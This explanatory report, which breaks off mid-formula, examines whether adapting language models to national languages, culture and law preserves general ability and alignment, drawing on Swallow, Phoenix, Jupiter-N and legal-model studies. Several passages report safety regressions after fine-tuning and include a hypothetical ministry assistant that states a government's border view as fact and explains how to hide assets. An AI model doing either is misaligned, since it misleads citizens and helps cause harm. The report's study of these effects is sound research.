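# Does Adapting a Large Language Model to Local Culture and Law Preserve Its Alignment and General Abilities?

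## What happens to a model when it is adapted to a country?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and they often work poorly for small languages and small legal systems. Governments, universities and firms elsewhere therefore adapt an existing model, changing it to fit one country's language, customs or law. People in the field often call the result a sovereign model.

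Builders of sovereign models commonly promise that adaptation preserves the original model's strengths. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (HTX and Mistral AI, 2026) presents a model for Singapore's public sector as evidence that deep adaptation is possible "with minimal degradation to broad-spectrum intelligence and alignment". HTX is a technology agency under Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, and Mistral is the French company that made the original model. Here, general ability means performance outside the adapted field in reasoning, mathematics, coding, other languages, following instructions and using tools. General alignment means the original model's refusal of harmful requests, its honesty, its even-handedness and the stability of its values across subjects and languages.

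Countries adapt models because few of them can afford to build one. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) makes the same point in explaining why the company offers localised versions of its own models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists about 6 million processor-hours for Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION project used about 76,000, roughly one-eightieth as many, to adapt a version of Meta's Llama of the same size. Such figures usually cover only the final training run. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts the final run of a model adapted for the information company Thomson Reuters at under $450,000, and the whole development at about $40 million. Adaptation is still far cheaper than building a model, and the government keeps the adapted weights. Lu and colleagues point out that a government that relies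 on a foreign supplier gives up some control over how the model treats national history and may lose the service without warning.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a large collection of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next. In symbols, they reduce the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of this process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, followed by a shorter run on long documents.

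The product is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently answer questions. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models treat an instruction as text to complete. Given a question about tenancy law, a base model may answer it, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Further stages turn this into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model pairs of prompts and good answers, and it learns to imitate the answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which most developers then refine with people's judgments. In the older method, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the second model. It takes a prompt x with a chosen and a rejected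 answer and minimises

−log σ( β [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ] ), where h(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one grows relative to the frozen copy's. Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems.

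All of this takes much less time than pretraining. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to make. Ettinger and colleagues attribute about 47 of those days to the base model and nine to everything afterwards.

Most refusals come from those later stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 model at each stage by giving it harmful requests and having another model judge whether its answers gave real help. The harmful compliance rate is the share of these requests that the model fulfils, so lower is safer. On SORRY-Bench, the rate fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised it, and the finished assistant's rate was 3.9%. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% but ended at 9.8%. So the developer's own training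 after supervised fine-tuning, which had other aims, had already undone part of the refusal behaviour before anyone else adapted the model.

The base model's 39% is well short of 100%, partly because rambling answers are not useful and partly because base models have already learned some refusal behaviour from their training text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that a few opening words can trigger this behaviour. An apologetic opening made a base model refuse both harmful requests and harmless ones (over-refusal), including a question about stopping a Python program. So post-training mainly adds the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

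Developers differ in how well they train models to refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a widely available instruction-tuned model, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a test. An adapted version with the same refusals would still comply with most of those requests.

### The ways to adapt a model, from lightest to heaviest

Suppose the justice ministry of a small country wants an assistant that answers citizens' questions about tenancy, employment and family law in the national language. It could choose among options that already exist.

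The lightest form of adaptation is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation. The ministry might use one to make the model reply in the national language, apply national law and mention the legal aid office. The next lightest is retrieval. When a citizen asks about a deposit, software searches the ministry's database for the relevant statute and pastes it into the prompt, so that the model can answer from that text. Lu and colleagues cite a Singaporean training agency that uses retrieval to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

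A system prompt and a retrieval database can change what the model says without changing its weights, so removing them restores the original model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the lightest method that involves training. The ministry would collect some thousands of legal questions with model answers. It would freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

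W′ = W + BA.

For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, low-rank adaptation with a rank of 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes using this rank to adapt Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion weights, to the Welsh language and British social norms. The training run took nine and a quarter hours on eight processors.

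Full fine-tuning uses the same kind of examples but updates every weight. Continued pretraining is more intensive still. The ministry would resume training the model on next-token prediction, using billions of words from statutes, judgments, parliamentary debates and newspapers, and would normally need to fine-tune it afterwards. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), on a Slovene model, treats national adaptation as these two phases. Continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens for the SEA-LION model above and a trillion for Singapore's Phoenix.

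LoRA, full fine-tuning and continued pretraining all change how the model computes its answers. LoRA keeps the original weights, and the ministry could switch off what it adds, but the assistant that citizens use runs on the original weights and the addition combined. All three methods can therefore cause forgetting, the loss of an ability or behaviour that the model had before. This can happen because the same weights serve many tasks, and training on leases favours any change that predicts leases better, even if it makes the model worse at algebra or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

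Training a model on a new language can damage its other abilities unnoticed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) reports a small experiment that continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 base model on Basque. The model was tested on puzzles that need no particular language, such as working out from examples that the task is to pick the largest number in a list. Its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 20.1% after training without English, but only to 43.4% when English made up a fifth of the training text. The two versions predicted Basque about equally well, so the usual measure of training progress did not reveal the damage. Most of the damage came at the very start of training. Without English, the weights moved further in the first ten steps than in the entire mixed run. Mixing in data like the original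 training data is called replay, and most national projects now use some.

### Two starting points

Adaptation may start from an instruction-tuned model or from a base model, and the word "preserve" means something different in each case.

Further training can damage the alignment already in an instruction-tuned model's weights. Chen and colleagues started from such a model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They warn that ordinary continued pretraining disproportionately harms what a model gained in post-training, and they had to blend the new weights with the old ones to recover it. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) points to a likely reason, which is that raw documents look very unlike the conversations that taught the model to behave as an assistant. One way to avoid the problem is to train the base model on the documents and then apply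 the resulting weight changes to the instruction-tuned version.

A base model has little alignment to lose, so whoever adapts it must add the alignment. Phoenix, for example, began as a base version of Mistral Medium 3.1. Its developers put it through the trillion tokens of continued pretraining and a further stage on long documents. They then fine-tuned it on about 16 billion tokens of instruction data, with a larger Mistral model as teacher, and on 22 billion tokens about Singapore. The last stage was preference optimisation. How well Phoenix refuses harmful requests depends mainly on what went into those later stages. Teaching a model a full set of assistant skills is hard on a national budget. *Typhoon-S* (2026), from a Thai project, reports that base models adapted this way often know their region well but trail the leading models in following instructions and using tools.

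The fair comparison for such a model is the original developer's own instruction-tuned version, since the ministry could have used that instead. HTX and Mistral make this comparison for ability, at an intermediate stage. General knowledge scores held steady, at 0.864 against 0.860, while the score on a test of mathematics with images fell from 0.738 to 0.661. For safety, they compare Phoenix with other developers' models. They report that it blocked a good share of harmful requests involving images, 97.6%, but they don't give the original's score, so we can't tell whether safety improved or declined, and the "alignment" half of their promise remains untested.

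The term "base model" can be misleading in technical reports. Drayson and Chen and colleagues both use it for their starting point, although each began with a model that could already converse and refuse requests. Developers also can't always choose their starting point. The Swallow team built two models in its Japanese family, *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), from base models and one from a finished assistant, because Alibaba had not released the base version at that size.

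### Three claims in one promise

Adaptation preserves the original model if its general ability is intact, it still refuses harmful requests, and its values and even-handedness have not changed. The justice ministry could see any one of these conditions fail while the others hold.

The ministry might begin with a system prompt that includes a line telling the assistant to present the government's view of a disputed border as settled fact. The assistant would do mathematics as well as before and would still decline to help forge a signature, but it would no longer be even-handed. With retrieval alone and no such line, it would probably keep its abilities, its refusals and its even-handedness. If the ministry next used LoRA to train the assistant on 20,000 legal questions, all with full and helpful answers, it would still do algebra and stay politically balanced. But it would now explain how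 to hide assets from a divorcing spouse, because none of those examples showed a refusal. Full fine-tuning on court documents might instead produce an assistant that refuses properly and stays neutral but can no longer write working code. Finally, the ministry might continue the pretraining of a base model and write its own alignment data. That assistant could refuse more harmful requests than the original developer's version and still repeat the ministry's opinions on every political subject.

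These outcomes are illustrations, but retraining a real model also improved one measure and worsened another. Chen and colleagues made Snowdon, an intermediate model in the development of Thomson, by retraining the values of Qwen3.5 to make its answers on contested political subjects more balanced. Snowdon is a company's model, but a government could use the same method. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while its resistance to adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, fell from 95.9 to 78.8. In a separate test with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its refusal score fell by only 0.8 points, so a developer who ran that test alone would have reported almost no loss. After much more training, Thomson scored 93.4 on the adversarial test.

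The average score for general ability rose from 73.5 to 75.3, but the gain came entirely from one of the nine categories, work with long documents, which rose from 53.0 to 74.6. The mean of the other eight fell from 76.0 to 75.4, with losses in factual accuracy, coding and languages. The model's values changed a great deal, on purpose and arguably for the better, so it would be false to say that the original's values were preserved.

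Jupiter-N, the Welsh and British model, is a lighter adaptation that Drayson compared directly with its starting point. It scored 94.0% on school-level mathematics, against 93.6% before adaptation. On a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, with reasoning off, the harm score fell from 78.6% to 73.4%. Safety on that test therefore improved slightly, but the model still carried out most of what it should have refused. Drayson did not test even-handedness, although the training data included about 1,400 examples of advice on British customs written by another of Alibaba's models.

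## Does training on a national language and culture reduce general ability?

Training on a national language and culture can reduce general ability, but the loss varies widely between projects. Some national models have gained knowledge of their own country while keeping their mathematics, science and coding scores close to the original model's. Others have lost more than 25 points on a single test. Most of the direct evidence comes from Japan. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) say they know of no language besides Japanese with both a wide range of adapted models and good tests of cultural knowledge.

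### Qwen3 Swallow

In February 2026, the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a Japanese national research institute, released Qwen3 Swallow, which adapts three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The 8B and 32B models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. The 30B-A3B model is a mixture of experts, which selects a few groups of weights for each token, about 3 billion of its 30 billion in all. Before the release, a Swallow Project developer described the goal as beating Qwen3 in Japanese while matching it in English.

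The continued pretraining used about 200 billion tokens, nearly half of them from Japanese web pages. The rest included English web text and encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, and matching sentences in Japanese and English. To maintain the original model's ability to converse and reason, the Swallow team also added conversations and solved problems with the reasoning written out, which most developers keep for later stages. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, with 2.1 million examples for the 8B model and 1.1 million for the other two, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

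The results below compare each model with Alibaba's own finished version of the same size.

| Model | Starting point | Knowledge of Japan | English average | English result against Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Base model | +4.6 points | 0.694 | No higher |
| 30B-A3B | Base model | +3.6 points | 0.732 | Lower on average and on many tasks |
| 32B | Instruction-tuned model | +3.9 points | 0.792 | Higher on many tasks |

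Translation from English into Japanese improved by 7.3 points for the 30B-A3B model and 2.6 for the 32B. All three sizes also gained almost four points on the Japanese version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Swallow team tested the 8B model after each stage and found that its knowledge of Japan and its translation ability came almost entirely from continued pretraining and hardly changed afterwards. Fine-tuning mainly raised its scores on university exams, science and mathematics. Reinforcement learning further raised its scores on the hardest tests, including those in science and coding, although it used only mathematics problems.

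So the project met its Japanese goal at every size and its English goal at one size out of three.

### What the English scores can and cannot show

The comparison can't establish that larger models forget less, though the results in the table appear to fit that pattern. The 8B and 30B-A3B models began as Alibaba's base models but were compared with Alibaba's finished assistants. Any gap could therefore come from Japanese text displacing some ability, from a university's post-training being weaker than a large company's, or from both. The 32B model began as a finished assistant, so it already had Alibaba's post-training.

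The 30B-A3B model also has a different architecture, mixture-of-experts. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) reports on continued pretraining of another such model on many languages at once. The model improved consistently in the other languages but got slightly worse in English. Most of the training text was not English, so a small loss in English was to be expected, and we can learn little from it about whether the architecture is to blame.

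One comparison in the 8B project involves no post-training by Alibaba. After continued pretraining, the model scored higher than Qwen3 8B Base on almost every test, including competition mathematics and coding. This is good evidence against a large general loss, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because the new training text also contained worked reasoning, which could have raised the scores by more than the Japanese text lowered them. A clean test would train the same base model twice, with Japanese text in only one run, and then give both versions the same post-training.

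Results were less favorable in an outside test, *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026), which compared the Swallow and Qwen3 models on operations research, the mathematics of finding the best schedule, route or mix of products. Each model wrote a Python program to solve each word problem, and a computer ran the program and checked its answer. On the English problems, Swallow scored an average of 18.7 points lower than Qwen3 at 8B and 13.7 points lower at 32B. On the same problems in Japanese, it scored 23.5 points lower at 8B and 7.4 points lower at 32B.

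Some of that gap comes from formatting rather than mathematical ability. An answer scored zero if the model did not mark off its program as a block of code. On one set of 203 problems, Swallow 8B failed to do this in 37.9% of its English answers, compared with 20.7% for Qwen3 8B. But missing blocks don't explain the whole gap, because among the answers that did contain a block, about 20% of Swallow's were right, compared with 49% of Qwen3's.

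The choice of software mattered even more. When Jinnai asked for programs using a different solver, PuLP, for the same 203 problems, Swallow 32B solved 31.5% in English and Qwen3 32B solved 2.0%. Swallow 32B also scored 16.1 points higher than Qwen3 32B on the hardest set of problems with the original solver. These results are weak evidence of a general decline in reasoning, and suggest that the two models are good at using different software.

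Targeted training can also change results quickly. CyberAgent, Jinnai's company, fine-tuned Swallow 8B further on reasoning tasks that included this kind of problem. The resulting model solved 85.2% of the 203 English problems with the original solver, up from 12.3% for Swallow 8B.

Some losses don't appear in benchmark scores. The Swallow Project's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026), the public description of the largest model, credits the training with preventing catastrophic forgetting in mathematics and coding, both of which were in the training mix. The same page warns that the developers did not train the model to use tools and that users can't turn off its step-by-step reasoning, which they can do with Qwen3. A justice ministry that wants its assistant to search a database of statutes would care more about tool use than about competition mathematics.

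### A science loss in GPT-OSS Swallow

The same team adapted two of OpenAI's open models, with 20 and 120 billion weights, on about 400 billion tokens of a similar mix. OpenAI had not released base versions, so the team started from the finished assistants. The comparison is more direct than for the smaller Qwen3 models because each adapted model is compared with the model it started from.

According to the Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026), scores for knowledge of Japan rose by 13.0 points in the 20B model and 11.4 in the 120B. Scores on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, 60 problems in total, rose by 23.3 and 15.0 points, or 14 and 9 more correct answers. But the 120B model's score on GPQA in English fell by 8.6 points.

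The team did not settle on a cause but suggested that greedy decoding might be involved. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, which can make a reasoning model repeat itself and never reach an answer. The 120B model's score on the Japanese version of GPQA did not fall, which suggests that it still had the scientific knowledge and that something went wrong when it worked in English.

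In May 2026 the Swallow Project changed how it tests reasoning models. It now picks tokens partly at random, as is usual, and runs GPQA and the mathematics examination four times each, because both have few questions and a single run can be unreliable. The 8.6-point loss in the February result was measured with the old method, so on its own it is only weak evidence that the model lost scientific ability.

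Long documents are another gap. The Swallow Project's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1* (2026) states that the developers did not test the models on long-document tasks or train them on texts longer than about 32,000 tokens, a length that a long court file can exceed.

The Swallow Project's *Swallow LLM* reports that the team limited a decline in an earlier model by having a language model rewrite the training data. The team concluded that preserving the strengths of a strong starting model also depends on the quality of the new text.

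### Other national and regional models

Takase and Honda ran the same tests on four other Japanese models and on the models they were adapted from. The mathematics problems are at school level, and the exam questions cover many university subjects. Each cell gives the score before and after adaptation.

| Adapted model | Original | Mathematics, English | Mathematics, Japanese | Exams, English | Exams, Japanese | Quiz on Japan |
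|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.8 → 76.8 | 53.2 → 60.0 | 43.5 → 43.0 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 27.5 → 65.5 |
| Bakeneko 32B | Qwen2.5 32B (base model) | 92.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 84.0 | 61.1 → 71.9 | 51.0 → 64.9 | 48.4 → 51.2 |
| ABEJA 32B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 87.2 → 90.8 | 76.0 → 32.8 | 68.7 → 66.3 | 61.2 → 58.1 | 49.9 → 70.5 |
| ELYZA Shortcut 32B | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 87.2 → 61.6 | 76.0 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 61.7 | 61.2 → 62.9 | 49.9 → 61.7 |

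The older Swallow model comes close to what a government would want. Its quiz score more than doubled, and it lost two points or less in English. Bakeneko lost nothing on the general tests, but part of its gain comes from instruction tuning, which the model it was built from lacked. It also learned little about Japan. Less training may explain both results. The Swallow team reports that a related Bakeneko model had 18 billion tokens of continued pretraining, compared with 100 billion for a related ABEJA model.

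The two large losses are more likely to come from how each model writes out its answers in one language than from forgotten arithmetic, which would lower scores in both. ABEJA's model lost 43 points in Japanese mathematics, the language its developers were trying to improve, while its English mathematics got better. ELYZA's lost almost 26 points in English mathematics and only seven in Japanese. The way an answer is written can affect the score because the scoring program has to find the final number. The Swallow team found a similar fault in another ELYZA model, which sometimes left out the space or line break after a block of code, and they think this may have lowered its coding score. Users would still notice some of these faults, but a developer could probably fix them more easily than lost arithmetic.

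Takase and Honda also compared a wider group of models. Scores on general tests in Japanese rose with the logarithm of all the computing used in training, whatever the language, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the computing used on Japanese text alone. The fit is loose, since each trend accounts for about 60% of the variation. If these trends hold, a country that adapts a foreign model starts with that model's general ability but still has to do roughly all the training needed for cultural knowledge. Much of the reason for adapting a model would disappear if that training reduced its general ability.

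Singapore's Phoenix was also uneven at an intermediate stage. Its general knowledge held steady, but its score in mathematics with images fell by almost eight points. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) used a lighter method in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They adapted three small and medium models to Québec French with LoRA, changing less than 1% of the weights, and trained them on 86 million tokens of books, news, forum posts and comments. The models improved on tests of Québec French and lost very little on tests of standard French.

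That result is reassuring for regional varieties of a language the model already knows. However, the tests of retention covered only review sentiment, paraphrases and reading comprehension, all in French, so they would have missed a loss in mathematics, coding or English. The amount of training was also tiny compared with that of national models. Khan and colleagues list 400 billion tokens for a Hindi model and up to 1.2 trillion for ALLaM, an Arabic model. The latter is about 14,000 times as many as they used.

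### Leaving out English, and what the loss curve misses

The Basque experiment described earlier, in which some English text protected the model, was one of several. Elhady and colleagues also adapted other base models to Basque, and Llama 2 to Arabic and Indonesian. They used about 4.5 billion tokens per language and trained each model once with English in the mix and once without.

Developers usually track a training run by its loss, the same prediction error that pretraining reduces, averaged per token on text held back from training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 3 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. The smaller Llama 2 model's perplexity on Basque text fell from 23.6 to 3.35 with English in the training data and to 3.58 without it, and the two curves look almost the same on a graph.

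The models differed greatly in their ability to use Basque. Elhady and colleagues gave them multiple-choice exams written in Basque, on which random guessing would score 25.6%. The original model scored 27.4%, the version trained with English included scored 34.1%, and the version trained without English scored 28.9%. Training on Basque alone had taught the model to predict Basque text but hardly improved its ability to answer questions.

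For a larger Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, a developer who chose between the two versions by their loss would have picked the one that did worse on the exams. The version without English had slightly better perplexity, 2.79 against 2.82, but it scored 35.2% on the exams, while the other scored 42.5%.

The reason is that the two measures test different skills. Each exam prompt contained a few solved questions followed by a new one, and the model had to work out from the examples what kind of answer was wanted. This is called in-context learning, and most web pages and news articles give a model little practice in it. Loss on held-back Basque text measures only how well the model predicts more text like its training text. Predicting such text rarely requires in-context learning, so the loss barely reflects that skill.

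The problem is worse because exam scores are slow to show it. In the run without English, accuracy on the language-free puzzles fell to almost zero within the first few steps and only partly recovered, but the run with English did not begin to pull ahead on the exams until about step 3,000 of 10,000. Elhady and colleagues found an earlier sign by measuring how likely the model considered right and wrong exam answers. With English in the mix, wrong answers soon became less likely and right ones did not. Without English, both became much less likely in the first few steps, and the model never separated them as well.

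So a developer can't judge a training run by its loss curve alone, even a smooth, falling one. A short puzzle test every hundred steps or so would take little compute, and in this experiment would have exposed the collapse almost immediately.

English seems to help by making the change of language less abrupt. When Elhady and colleagues included English only in the first tenth of training, the Basque model scored 35.1% on the exams and 42.9% on the puzzles, about the same as with English throughout. They got a similar result without English by repeatedly averaging the model's weights with their earlier values, which makes the weights change more slowly. LoRA on Basque alone protected most of the puzzle score but raised the exam score by less than a point. Lower learning rates, which make each training step smaller, neither prevented the damage nor taught the model more Basque.

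Adding English text to the training does not fully prevent the loss. Llama 2 originally scored 44.7% on the puzzles, but only 32.6% after training on Arabic with English and 30.8% after training on Indonesian with English. Newer models lost less. Llama 3.1's puzzle score barely changed after training on Basque alone, probably because the model could already predict Basque fairly well. Today's national projects start from much stronger models, so most of them should face a smaller risk than Llama 2 did. The risk is greatest for languages that the original model handles poorly, which are often the ones that most need an adapted model.

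Fine-tuning a finished assistant can do similar damage. In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on instructions and answers in 11 non-English languages. Its average score on five English tests fell from 0.372 to 0.178, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 0.735 to 0.182. Its average in other languages, which the training was meant to improve, also fell, from 0.405 to 0.301.

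When Aggarwal and colleagues instead began with a base model and first fine-tuned it on English instructions similar to the multilingual ones, the English average rose from 0.247 to 0.265 after the multilingual stage. They conclude that the two sets of instructions must resemble each other. That may be right, but this model also had much less to lose, since even after the gain it scored far below where Meta's assistant had started. The result is of limited use to a ministry that wants to adapt a good assistant, because the ministry rarely has the original developer's instructions to imitate.

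### Forgetting that an average hides

A model's average score can stay level while it loses some facts and learns others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They counted a question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, and as a gain if the reverse happened.

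Lucky guesses complicate the count. On a test with k options, they estimate the share of answers that were right by luck as (1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is the model's accuracy. Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance alone:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after adaptation. About 10% of its first answers were lucky guesses, and 30% of those, or 3% of all questions, would be wrong the second time. If 12% of the questions went from right to wrong, about 9% represents real forgetting, which the unchanged average would not show.

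Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 pairs of models on 12 public tests. The closest cases to national adaptation are Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by further pretraining general models on code or mathematics. These models showed little to moderate forgetting, spread over many subjects. Forgetting was greater in the mathematics models than in the coding models, and somewhat lower in larger models. Training on one subject rarely improved the others.

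None of these was a national model, and a new language may disturb a model in ways that more code does not. The study is still useful because it covers large commercial training runs. Harmon and colleagues report much less forgetting than most earlier laboratory work, which often trained models on a series of narrow tasks. The Swallow models differ from the Llama 2 experiments in the same way. A well-funded project with a broad mix of data is likely to lose less than the small experiments suggest, but a project that trains on a narrow set of local documents may lose more. Among the models that Harmon and colleagues tested, those trained on narrow sets of coding problems forgot a lot, while a family trained on a mix of subjects forgot less and gained more.

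Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the most on questions about culture and general knowledge. This could matter for a national model, which normally learns about the country before fine-tuning. However, the average scores of Swallow's 8B model on knowledge of Japan held steady through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because these are averages, we don't know whether the model forgot some facts about Japan and learned others.

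Some of what is scored as forgotten is still in the model. When Harmon and colleagues read the answers, they found coding models that followed instructions less closely. Such a model might answer a question about an American president and then add a piece of code containing another answer. The scoring program could not always identify the intended answer. Showing the model some examples of the right format reduced the problem.

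### Where in the model the change happens

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. The first layers turn words into an internal representation, the middle layers do much of the processing of meaning, and the last layers turn the result back into words. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, studied how continued pretraining on a second language changes these layers in models of several sizes and designs. They conclude that the layers near the input and output adjust to the new language, while shared middle layers, which they call a semantic hub, keep the ability to solve tasks.

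Their main evidence comes from swapping layers between the original and the adapted model. In one case they exchanged half of all the weights, and performance fell by only 0.3%. If training on the new language had greatly changed the middle layers, the exchange should have seriously reduced performance. They also found that most of the adaptation happens in attention, the part of each layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention weights changed more than the others, and restoring the original ones substantially reduced performance.

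A Swahili model offers some support. The French company LightOn made one version of Qwen3 8B that reasons in Swahili and another that specialises in English. *Qwen3-8B-SW* reports that moving layers 13 to 22 of the English model into the Swahili one raised its score on school mathematics in Swahili from 93.2% to 96.1%. Middle layers from an English model can evidently work between Swahili input and output layers. But they worked slightly better than the Swahili model's own middle layers, so the Swahili training had not left those layers in the best possible state.

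If this account is right, a national model will mostly lose skill in reading and writing and will keep its knowledge and reasoning. Several of the losses above seem to fit this pattern. ABEJA's model did badly at mathematics only in Japanese, ELYZA's did badly mostly in English, and GPT-OSS Swallow's science score fell in English but not in Japanese. Each model could still do the task in one language, as expected if the ability sits in a middle part of the model that both languages share.

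Other losses are harder to explain. The puzzles in the Basque experiment consist of numbers and single letters and need no particular language, yet the Llama 2 model's score on them collapsed. Changes in attention could be responsible, since in-context learning depends on looking back at earlier examples. Elhady and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the weights as a whole moved very far in the first steps. A shared middle may survive only when the language changes gradually enough. It would then depend on careful development, and not every adapted model would be guaranteed to have it.

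The operations research results don't fit well either. Swallow 8B scored lower than Qwen3 8B in both languages, even when only correctly formatted answers were counted. Swallow may have lost ability in its middle layers, or the gap may come from Alibaba's stronger post-training. A developer could check by putting the original model's middle layers into the adapted model and repeating the test. If the score recovered, the ability was lost from the middle layers during adaptation. If it didn't, the cause is probably in the outer layers or the fine-tuning, and more training examples would be the first thing to try.

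## Does training on a country's law reduce general ability?

Training a model on a country's law can reduce its general ability. In a Brazilian experiment, training on legal text alone lowered performance in almost every other subject. Mixing in general text reduces the loss, but studies that compare a legal model with its original still find some. Most of the evidence comes from research models and company data rather than from models that governments use.

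Unlike training that adds a new language, legal training usually uses statutes and judgments in a language the original model can already process. A loss of general ability after legal training is therefore harder to attribute to a sudden change of language.

### Brazilian law and 53 other subjects

In *Juru*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2024) compared Sabiá-2 Small, a Portuguese base model, before and after continued pretraining on 1.9 billion tokens of Brazilian legal text. About 90% of the text was academic writing on law, and the rest was federal legislation and decisions of the Supreme Federal Court. They added no general text because they wanted to see the effect of legal text alone.

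After training on law, the model's average on two law exams rose from 65.2% to 72.0%. But on national exams for undergraduates in 53 other subjects, it scored lower than the original model in 48. The largest drop was 14 points, in speech therapy, while its score in medicine rose by 13 points. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found no clear link between the type of subject and the size of the loss.

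The losses are better established than the gain. If rises and falls were equally likely, 48 or more falls out of 53 would happen less than once in a billion tries. The law average is based on fewer than 200 questions, and the improvement is seven or eight more right answers. The team also chose the saved version of the model that scored highest on those same questions, which biases the result upward. They collected their training text after the exams were published, so it may have included some of the answers.

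An early English-language legal model, presented in *SaulLM-7B* (2024) and built on Mistral-7B, had a related problem of weaker reasoning. To avoid this, *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) trained larger models on text that included about 2% general sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and another 5% mathematics.

Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company behind Sabiá, now also trains its commercial models on Brazilian law. In *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report that its largest model scored 97.4% on a test of federal legislation, up from 77.8% for its predecessor. The test involves identifying which law an extract comes from, or which extract comes from a given law. The drafting score on exams for would-be judges hardly improved, from 4.97 to 5.08 out of 10. The average on 13 Brazilian exams, in subjects including accounting and medicine, rose from 82.4% to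 86.6%. But Laitz and colleagues neither name the model they started from nor give its scores, so we can't tell whether the legal training reduced its general ability.

### LegalOne and its cautious start

*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort from Tsinghua University and its partners. They built three models for Chinese law, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. They first continued pretraining (which they call mid-training) on about 100 billion tokens, 60% legal and 40% general. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 500,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on legal tasks such as reciting statutes and predicting judgments. They decided in advance to accept some loss in skills such as advanced coding in order to prioritize legal reasoning.

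The researchers designed their method around two obstacles. They could not replay Alibaba's original training data because they did not have it. Alibaba had also finished training its base models at a very low learning rate. A model learns little new material at that rate, but raising the rate quickly can erase what it learned earlier.

Their answer was to begin with text that the model finds easy. They measured the perplexity of every document under a small Qwen3 base model, threw out those above 30, and sorted the rest into groups. Li and colleagues assume that text with low perplexity resembles the original training data and can stand in for replay. While the learning rate climbs, almost all the training text comes from the most familiar group. The probability of drawing from group i is

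P(i) = w(i) · exp[λ f(i) (1 − α)] / Σ w(j) · exp[λ f(j) (1 − α)],

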